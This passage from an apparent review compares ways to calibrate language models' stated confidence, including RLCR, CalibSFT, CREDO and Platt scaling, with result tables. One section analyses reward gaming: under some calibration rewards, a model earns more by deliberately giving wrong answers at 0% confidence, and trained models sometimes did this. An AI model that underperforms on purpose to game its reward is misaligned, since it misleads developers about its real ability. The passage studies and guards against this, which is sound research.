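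Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets and marked them right or wrong. They then trained low-rank adapters so that when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, its probability of "yes" matched these marks. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat the untrained methods. Changing the weights this way usually generalized better to new kinds of questions than using a probe on the unmodified model.

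The training also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Average ECE over six models was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC barely changed (0.702 and 0.716). The researchers also held back 2,000 answers to fit a temperature after training, so their method combines training with rescaling. The method counts as calibration training only if the adapted model also writes the answers.

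### Repairing token probabilities after preference training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied four models that RLHF or DPO had made overconfident on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters on 3,000 exam questions, using ordinary cross-entropy loss on the letter of the right answer. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), although an explicit calibration term made little difference and they left it out of the reported results. If the method works, it does so because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule.

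The table shows the ECE of the chosen letter's probability. The exam questions are the same kind as the training questions, and ARC is a set of school science questions not used in training.

| Model | Exams, before | Exams, temperature | Exams, CFT | ARC, before | ARC, temperature | ARC, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
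| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy on the exams also rose, by 1 to 4 percentage points. However, a single fitted temperature calibrated the probabilities of all four options better than CFT did on the exams, for every model. CFT was therefore better for someone who only needs to know whether to trust the chosen answer, but not for someone who needs the probabilities of the alternatives.

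A more intensive version also trained on the text of the questions and added a loss term that penalized miscalibration. It raised exam accuracy to between 60% and 85%, but its ECE on the exams was higher than CFT's for all four models. Without the penalty, accuracy was about 90% and calibration was poor. With only the penalty, the model guessed at random, so its ECE was near zero and its accuracy was 25%.

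Xiao and colleagues explain this with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can reach while its ECE is zero. Below that threshold, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy, and above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some miscalibration is unavoidable. The claim about the non-calibratable regime is true by definition, and the threshold is hard to locate. The threshold also can't be a general limit on confidence in the chosen answer, because a model that gets 83% of questions right and gives every chosen answer a probability of 83% has an ECE of zero, like the constant 62% model in the first section. The regimes are more useful as a description of what happened in training, where pushing for more accuracy made the models overconfident again.

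#### Training for higher entropy

In August 2026, four of the same researchers and a colleague published a different method. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, wanted calibration that would carry over to new kinds of questions, which a fitted temperature often doesn't. Their method, CALM, is a bilevel optimization, which means that one optimization runs inside another:

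- The inner one fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy, after multiplying every token's score by an adjustable factor and adding an adjustable shift.
- The outer one chooses these factors and shifts so that the fine-tuned model's probabilities on held-out questions are as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy.

Solving this exactly would require second derivatives over billions of weights, so CALM approximates it with a few ordinary training steps at a time. The outer optimization needs no marked answers, although the researchers chose each method's training settings by comparing ECEs, which does require them. Entropy is not a proper scoring rule, and it is highest when all the options have the same probability, however accurate the model is. Raising it therefore improves an overconfident model's calibration only up to a point, and the inner optimization is meant to prevent raising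 entropy too far.

They tested the same four models on multiple-choice exams, after fitting each method either on general instructions or on exam questions. The ECEs were:

| Model | Before | Temperature, general | CALM, general | Temperature, exams | CALM, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
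| Olmo2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

CALM transferred better from general instructions for three of the four models, but a temperature fitted on exam questions was better than CALM for all four. The transfer also reduced Mistral's accuracy on the exams from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 5.8 points. Results for these two models varied noticeably across repeated training runs.

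In a second test, the models wrote free-form answers to trivia questions. CALM, trained on one trivia set and tested on another, reduced the average ECE of sampling-based confidence from 0.085 to 0.067. The reduction came mostly from Vicuna and Mistral, while ECE hardly changed for the other two models.

Jin and colleagues also reran CFT on exam questions and got an ECE of about 0.24 for every model, compared with 0.024 to 0.065 in the original paper. The rerun raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points instead of 1 to 4, so it probably trained the models harder. That would fit the earlier finding that a model's confidence keeps rising during fine-tuning after its accuracy on new questions has levelled off. Either way, a developer can't rely on plain fine-tuning to produce the ECEs in the first table.

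### Correcting the reward model

Another approach is to prevent the damage during RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the reward models that score responses cause overconfident wording. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and added a random confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each response. One reward model had scored the better response higher in 92% of the pairs. This dropped to 41% when the better response had a low confidence rating and the worse one a high rating. When the two responses were identical apart from the rating, the more confident one nearly always scored higher.

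The researchers propose two repairs, both for verbalized confidence and both named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to score a better response higher when its stated confidence is high, and a worse response higher when its stated confidence is low. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. If r is the score of a response with the confidence removed, m the running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

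$$r + 2\,(r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the average score is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 3 at 100% confidence and 1 at 0% confidence. A response that scores 0 earns −1 at 100% confidence and 1 at 0%. Neither repair needs answers marked right or wrong, so both could work for conversations that have no single right answer.

For Llama3-8B on school mathematics, ECE was 0.257 with ordinary PPO, 0.191 with PPO-M and 0.155 with PPO-C. The models' confidence remained poor at ranking answers, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56. This is partly because the PPO-C reward for a given response is linear in the confidence s, so the best confidence is always 0% or 100%. A response only slightly better than average should get the same 100% as an excellent one. PPO-C therefore discourages confidence in bad answers but does not reward the model for distinguishing 60% from 90%.

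### A reward for the right probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, replaced this kind of adjustment with a proper scoring rule. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain it is, and a confidence q. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

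$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown in the first section. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, because any other value adds a penalty. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 90% earns 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45 on average, and stating 70% earns 0.49. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

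Rewarding calibration alone could reduce accuracy, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this strategy earns exactly 0, which is less than the expected reward of p² for giving an answer with a nonzero probability p of being right and reporting p as the confidence.

RLCR rewards a model less for improving on questions it usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a plain correctness reward, both improvements add 0.10.

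The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On new questions of this kind, the ECE of the model's verbalized confidence was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the correctness reward. (RLCR was also slightly ahead of separately trained classifiers.)

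### When giving up pays better

Not every proper scoring rule can take the place of the Brier penalty. With the log loss, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). At p = 0.5 the best report is still 50%, but it earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The log loss has no upper limit, so the penalty for being honestly unsure can exceed what a right answer is worth. Doubling the Brier penalty has a similar effect. The table gives the expected reward when the model reports its true chance of being right:

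| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model does better by giving up when its chance of success is below 50% under the doubled penalty, or below about 65% under the log loss.

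In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. When a model reports its true chance of being right, a small increase in that chance changes the expected reward in proportion to how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one at that confidence. With a proper scoring rule, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that a right answer at close to 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. In RLCR, both earn 0 at 0% confidence, so it only just passes, and any heavier weight on the Brier penalty would make it fail.

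They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. On a set of questions like the one used for RLCR, its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. But on BigMath, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9% with the doubled penalty and 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone, even though the theory predicts that the model would give up on many of these problems. A model can score higher by gaming an unsafe reward, but it won't necessarily learn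 to do so in training. Capping confidence just short of 0% and 100% and giving the log loss a small weight also removed the problem.

A safe reward can still lead to lower accuracy. One that Tan and colleagues designed passes their test but penalizes overconfidence more heavily than RLCR does. An answer with a 40% chance of being right receives only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under RLCR. On DeepMath, the model's accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower with this reward than with the correctness reward. The incentive to get hard problems right was probably too weak relative to the penalty for misjudging them, though this was a single model on a single set of problems.

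### Confidence values the model never tries

RLCR's derivation identifies the best confidence to report but doesn't show that training will teach a model to report it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) found that training often fails to do so, because models start with a very narrow range of confidences. Before any calibration training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, whether or not the answers were right.

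Reinforcement learning only reinforces what a model writes. Suppose a model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses to questions it answers correctly half the time, and "50%" in the other. "50%" receives a much higher average reward, but it is so rare that training initially pushes the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model used both values equally often. Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, the push towards any value is at most proportional to how often the model already uses it.

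Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model had changed how often it reported each of a few common confidence values until its average confidence matched its average accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

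1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and mark them.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between its own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 were right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%.
3. Choose the same number of responses for each target value. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
4. Train the model to write the target confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

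The targets in the example average 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), which is the true success rate for the question. The results for verbalized confidence, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, were:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
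| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR was also 1 to 2 points more accurate than RLCR alone. CalibSFT alone made ranking worse on questions outside mathematics, so it is better used to prepare a model for RLCR than to replace RLCR.

The researchers repeated this with four other confidence rewards. CalibSFT lowered the five methods' ECEs outside mathematics from between 0.24 and 0.48 to between 0.17 and 0.19. In these tests, starting with a broader range of confidences mattered more than the choice of reward. An ECE of 0.17 is still large, though, and none of the five rewards brought it lower, even with CalibSFT.

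The source of the supervised examples may matter too. Damani and colleagues also tried adding a supervised stage before RLCR, using the model's own solutions and uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration in their mathematics experiment, but accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly. CalibSFT, which uses only the model's own text, did not have this problem.

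### Confidence as a readout

CalibSFT keeps verbalized confidence and widens its range. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026), Fan, Gao and colleagues argue that writing the confidence as text is itself the problem.

The first is noise. If a model writes "60%" half of the time and "80%" the other half for the same answer, its expected Brier score is 0.01 higher (worse) than if it always wrote the average, 70%. This difference is the variance of the reports. A model can avoid it by always writing the same number for the same answer. But in their tests, the trained models used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values, and as a result, many right answers had exactly the same confidence as wrong ones.

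The second is that the training signal is indirect. A calibration loss can indicate which way to move a number and how far only if the number is a smooth function of the weights, which sampled text is not. The model receives a single reward for "80%", so training has to sample other values to determine whether they would receive a higher one.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is

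$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}$$

CREDO reads the model's confidence, c, from a token probability without sampling it, so c can take any value between 0 and 1 and can be trained by ordinary gradient descent with a squared error. Reinforcement learning still trains the reasoning and the answer. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome disagreed with the confidence, such as a failure at 90% confidence, on the reasoning that the model has more to learn from them. Because the confidence is a token probability, users see it only if the developer displays it.

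Part of the benefit is available without new training. The researchers took models trained in other ways and, instead of sampling the digits of the stated confidence, used the token probabilities to compute the average confidence. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC of a model trained only for correctness from 0.775 to 0.864, and RLCR's from 0.831 to 0.852. The ECEs hardly changed (RLCR's went from 0.159 to 0.163). Averaging therefore distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than sampling did, but it did not correct the overall level of confidence.

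Models trained with CREDO had a lower ECE than the other trained models when tested in an unfamiliar field. For models trained on computer code and tested on mathematics, ECE was 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with a plain correctness reward. In one run on mathematics, removing the written analysis of uncertainty lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9% but barely changed the ECE, which rose from 0.094 to 0.096. The drop in accuracy is surprising because the model writes the analysis after its answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that learning to reason about confidence also improves the answers.

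CREDO acknowledges that its training target is biased. Like CalibSFT's target, it blends the answer's own correctness with the share of attempts at the question that were right. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, but can tell from its reasoning that this particular answer is 90% likely to be right. With an equal blend and eight attempts per question, the model minimizes its expected training error by reporting about 77% confidence. The blend reduces noise in training, but it lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. An unblended target gave a lower ECE on code, although the equal blend had the best Brier scores.

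### Before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) avoids blending by having the model report its confidence twice, because it has different information each time. Before it reasons, it has only the question, so its confidence should be its chance of solving questions like this one. After it answers, its confidence can also reflect how the reasoning went.

The model therefore writes one confidence before its reasoning and another after its answer. During training, it answers each question several times. The target for the first confidence is the share of responses that are correct, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is correct. If six of ten responses are correct, the first target is 60% for all ten, and the second is 100% for the six correct ones and 0% for the other four. The reward adds four parts with equal weight: one for a correct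 answer, one for following the format, and a squared-error score for each confidence. The researchers train the first confidence alone for a while, because training everything together from the start caused difficulties.

Using the wrong target does more harm to the second confidence than to the first. If the first confidence were trained on whether an individual answer is correct, the target would be noisy, but the best report would still be 60%, because squared error is a proper scoring rule. If the second were trained on the share of right responses, the model would get the same target for its right and wrong answers to a question, so it would not learn to tell them apart.

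On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that used a single confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. CALIBER also gave the lowest ECE with a 30-billion-parameter model. Out of domain, it had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA, but not on SimpleQA. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on these out-of-domain questions.

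Unlike the others in this section, the first confidence could let a developer send a question with a low chance of success to a stronger model or a person before paying for any reasoning. The difference between the two confidences also shows whether the reasoning made the model more or less sure.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions

RLCR reduces overconfidence outside the training domain but doesn't remove it. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and tested them on other kinds of questions. The ECE of verbalized confidence was between 0.20 and 0.28, about half of what it was after training for correctness alone. RLCR also lowered accuracy on mathematics, which Damani and colleagues had not seen. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy was 2.0 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, and 7.4 for a Llama model distilled from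 DeepSeek-R1.

RL-ARC trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls when the two confidences differ. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. RL-ARC reduced out-of-domain ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of it for the Llama model.

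Lee and Lee attribute the improvement to the model noticing flaws in its reasoning, but part of it may have a simpler explanation in the reward formula. With the additional penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties had a weight of 1, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn the most reward at a stated confidence of about 58%. A model trained this way learns to report less than its true chance of being right. This lowers its ECE on questions where it would otherwise have been overconfident, but would make it underconfident on questions where its confidence was already accurate.

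## Which route does better in direct comparisons?

Few experiments compare calibration training with post-hoc calibration using the same model, the same graded answers and the same test questions. Damani and colleagues came close by training two copies of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy stated its own confidence and was trained with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty on that confidence to the reward for a correct answer. The other was rewarded only for correct answers, and the researchers then tried several ways of measuring its confidence. The best method was a classifier, which they made by fine-tuning a third copy of the model to predict from the question and the written solution whether the answer was correct.

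The "other" columns are averages over six question sets that none of the models trained on:

| Training and source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other | Brier, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, verbalized | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
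| Correctness reward, classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, verbalized | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both routes removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA. But the model trained for correctness got 63% of these questions right, so reporting 63% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233. The classifier's 0.22 and RLCR's 0.21 are only slightly better. Neither route's confidence scores are very informative about individual answers, and the two routes differ little.

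RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other question sets. The classifier scored worse there than a constant confidence would have (about 0.25), while RLCR scored better, mainly because it ranked right answers above wrong ones more often. Rescaling the classifier's output with marked answers from the new subjects would have lowered its ECE but barely changed its ranking.

Damani and colleagues did not include Platt or temperature scaling, but Platt scaling of the answer-token probabilities might have matched RLCR on HotpotQA. Those probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, almost equal to the share of wrong answers, as we would expect from a model that settles on its answer while reasoning. Yet their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest on HotpotQA, above RLCR's 0.69. Platt scaling would have kept this ranking and probably removed most of the calibration error by adjusting the probabilities with two constants.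 It probably would not have matched RLCR on the other datasets, where the AUROC was 0.60.

Training did less well when the experiment was repeated with mathematics. On mathematics questions, the classifier and RLCR both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17) and AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, a classifier trained with squared error performed about as well as RLCR, with the same Brier score (0.28) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.57 against 0.60). RLCR's large lead on unfamiliar questions therefore appeared in only one of the two experiments, and both used the same small model.

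Part of that lead depended on what the model wrote before stating its confidence. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip its analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on other subjects rose from 0.21 to 0.26 and its Brier score rose by the same amount, leaving it about as good as the classifier. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so prompting alone did not match training with RLCR's reward. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR might also transfer well because the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and because a single network can use what it computed for the answer to estimate its confidence.

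RLCR's confidences were still inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. If a question has one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct one. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other question sets, although by less than they did after training for correctness alone.

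### Platt scaling against training on scientific evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) includes the missing comparison, applying Platt scaling to both trained and untrained models. Each question gives a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from other experiments. The model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. This probability expresses confidence in a hypothesis rather than in the model's own answer, but the same metrics apply.

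The questions come from three fields: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. In each field, half of the hypotheses are true. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32,000 questions per field. They used a Brier reward to train two versions that write a probability, one with reasoning and one without. They used log loss to train the third, a classifier that produces its probability through an added output layer.

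To test Platt scaling, they split each field's 2,000 test questions in half, fitted the correction on one half and applied it to the other, and then swapped the halves. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of ECE:

| Model | Brier | Brier, Platt | Calibration error | Calibration error, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.310 | 0.060 | 0.661 |
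| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.752 |
| Trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.773 |
| Trained, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.733 |
| Trained classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.820 |

Before any correction, all four untrained models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50% (0.25), even though they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Platt scaling lowered their scores by 0.077 to 0.102, but it lowered the trained models' scores by only 0.001 to 0.007 because those models had little miscalibration left to remove. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves had slightly different corrections.

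These figures suggest that a developer could get most of the benefit of training from rescaling. For Qwen3 with reasoning, training lowered the Brier score by 0.090 and Platt scaling alone lowered it by 0.082, or 91% as much. Without reasoning, Platt scaling gave 73% of the improvement from training. Most of the rest came from better ranking, which Platt scaling cannot provide. After correction, Claude Opus 5 was slightly better than the trained model with reasoning (0.200 against 0.206), and only the classifier did much better than Claude Opus 5.

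Some of the gain from both routes probably came from learning that the researchers had balanced the test questions. The untrained models usually stated probabilities that were too low. Only about 9% of measurements in the drug data the hypotheses come from show a significant effect, so a low probability would be sensible for a model that doesn't know the questions are balanced. Platt scaling can correct the low probabilities with its intercept, and training can teach the model about the balance. When the researchers told the untrained models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but ranking got worse.

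Igoe and colleagues conclude that Platt scaling is no substitute for training because it requires marked answers from the field in question. This limits Platt scaling in fields with no past results, but in this comparison training also used marked answers from the same three fields, and many more of them.

The study also measured how far each model changed its probability when it saw another experimental result. Without training or reasoning, Qwen3's changes in log-odds were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. After training, they were close to the right size. Platt scaling could also correct some of this, since it multiplies every change in log-odds by the same slope. The trained classifier had the best overall forecasts, as measured by Brier score, but its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been.

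### Training for ranking instead of calibration

In selective prediction, a system answers a question only if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. At any given coverage, the error rate depends on how the answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves.

One way to measure this is to sort the answers from highest to lowest confidence, find the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on, and average these error rates. The average is called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Suppose a model gets three of four answers right. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, so AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so AURC is 0.52.

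In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this measure into a reward called RLSR. During training, they rank 1,536 responses by stated confidence and give higher-ranked responses more weight. The reward for each response is its weight if the answer is right and minus its weight if the answer is wrong. With four responses, the weights would be 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the penalty for a mistake would be about eight times as large for the most confident response as for the least confident.

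They compared RLSR with RLCR and with a plain correctness reward, again using Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA. "Top 10%" is the accuracy of the most confident tenth of the answers:

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AURC, HotpotQA | Top 10%, HotpotQA | AURC, other | Top 10%, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
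| RLCR | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

RLCR had by far the lowest ECE, but RLSR was better at selecting answers. One comparison held accuracy constant by using only questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLCR's average confidence was 45% on the right answers and 39% on the wrong ones, while RLSR's was 89% and 52%. RLCR had mostly lowered its confidence to a suitable average, whereas RLSR had learned to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, though it was still too confident in its mistakes.

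In principle, RLCR should teach a model to separate correct answers from incorrect ones too. To get the best Brier score it can, a model must use all the information it has about each answer, which would also give the best ranking it can produce. The result therefore reflects what training achieved in practice, and it fits the earlier finding that RLCR can lower ECE just by changing how often a model uses a few familiar confidence values.

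RLSR's reward is imperfect in a different way. If the other responses stay the same, a response with probability p of being right earns, on average, (2p − 1) times its weight. Whenever p is above 50%, this average is greatest at the highest possible rank, so the reward for a single response does not favor placing a 60% answer below a 90% one. The trained model still did not put all its likely answers at the top. On a set of medical questions, it gave 100% confidence to only 3% of its answers.

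The table also casts doubt on the clearest result in Damani and colleagues' experiment, that RLCR greatly improved ranking on unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.54 for the untrained model. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RLCR model, its AURC on unfamiliar subjects was slightly worse than the untrained model's. The results don't directly contradict each other, because AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking and the two groups used different training settings. But they suggest that RLCR's advantage in ranking new questions is not dependable.

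#### Temperature scaling and a target for accuracy

Luo and colleagues then applied the HotpotQA-trained models to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models got between 57% and 59% right overall, and the goal was at least 75% accuracy on the questions they answered rather than skipped. The researchers used 1,272 questions to select a confidence cut-off for each model and tested it on another 1,273.

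The model trained for correctness could not reach the target because even its most confident group of answers was only 66.6% right. Temperature scaling compressed its confidences to between 38% and 62%, but rescaling provably keeps the answers in the same order, so the most confident group contained the same answers and was still 66.6% right. Platt scaling would be unlikely to help either, since the slope Shen fitted was positive in all 22 combinations of model and question set, so it never reversed the order.

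RLCR and RLSR both reached the 75% target on the first set of questions, but only RLSR reached it on the test questions, with 78.9% compared with RLCR's 72.2%. These percentages come from very few answers, because both models would have passed at least 97% of the questions to a person. RLSR answered about 38 of the 1,273 questions and got 30 right, and RLCR answered about 18 and got 13 right. If one more of RLCR's answers had been right, it would have met the target too. The test is good evidence that rescaling can't fix a poor ranking, but weak evidence that RLSR is safer than RLCR in medicine.

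### Using both routes

A developer can also train a model and then rescale its confidence. In the study on scientific evidence, this combination gave the best Brier score, 0.171, because the trained classifier ranked hypotheses well but was still somewhat miscalibrated.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, a paper from November 2026, tests the combination on seven post-trained models. Its training method, DART, is based on the idea that a model should be less sure when a question has more than one reading. The researchers paired ambiguous sentences with clear versions. For example, "John and Anna are married" might mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and the clear version makes clear which. For each type of ambiguity, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations on the ambiguous and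 clear sentences to get a direction.

They then trained low-rank adapters on questions with known answers. If λ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, the loss for a question is

$$(1-\lambda)\times \text{log loss} \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{change outside the ambiguity directions})^2$$

λ is small for questions the model gets wrong, and training on them mostly teaches the answer. When the model already answers a question correctly with high probability, training mostly keeps its activations from changing, except along the ambiguity directions.

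On AmbigQA, a set of open questions that are often ambiguous, the token probabilities of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a smoothed calibration error of 0.543 before training. The error fell to 0.127 with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning and to 0.090 with DART. When DART used random directions instead of ambiguity directions, the error was 0.136. The choice of directions therefore mattered, but ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. DART's answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers than the ordinary fine-tuned model's did (F1 of 0.596 versus 0.628).

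The researchers applied four corrections to the models before and after training: temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, which fits a slightly more flexible curve than Platt scaling. These corrections substantially reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities. After correction, the trained models often still scored better on a measure that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions. The gains from training were generally smaller for verbalized confidence.

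Combining the two routes did not always give the sum of their separate gains. We should expect this when both remove the same overconfidence, since the second can correct only what the first has left. In the study of scientific evidence, when Qwen3 answered without reasoning, Platt scaling lowered the untrained version's Brier score by 0.102 but the trained version's by only 0.001.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

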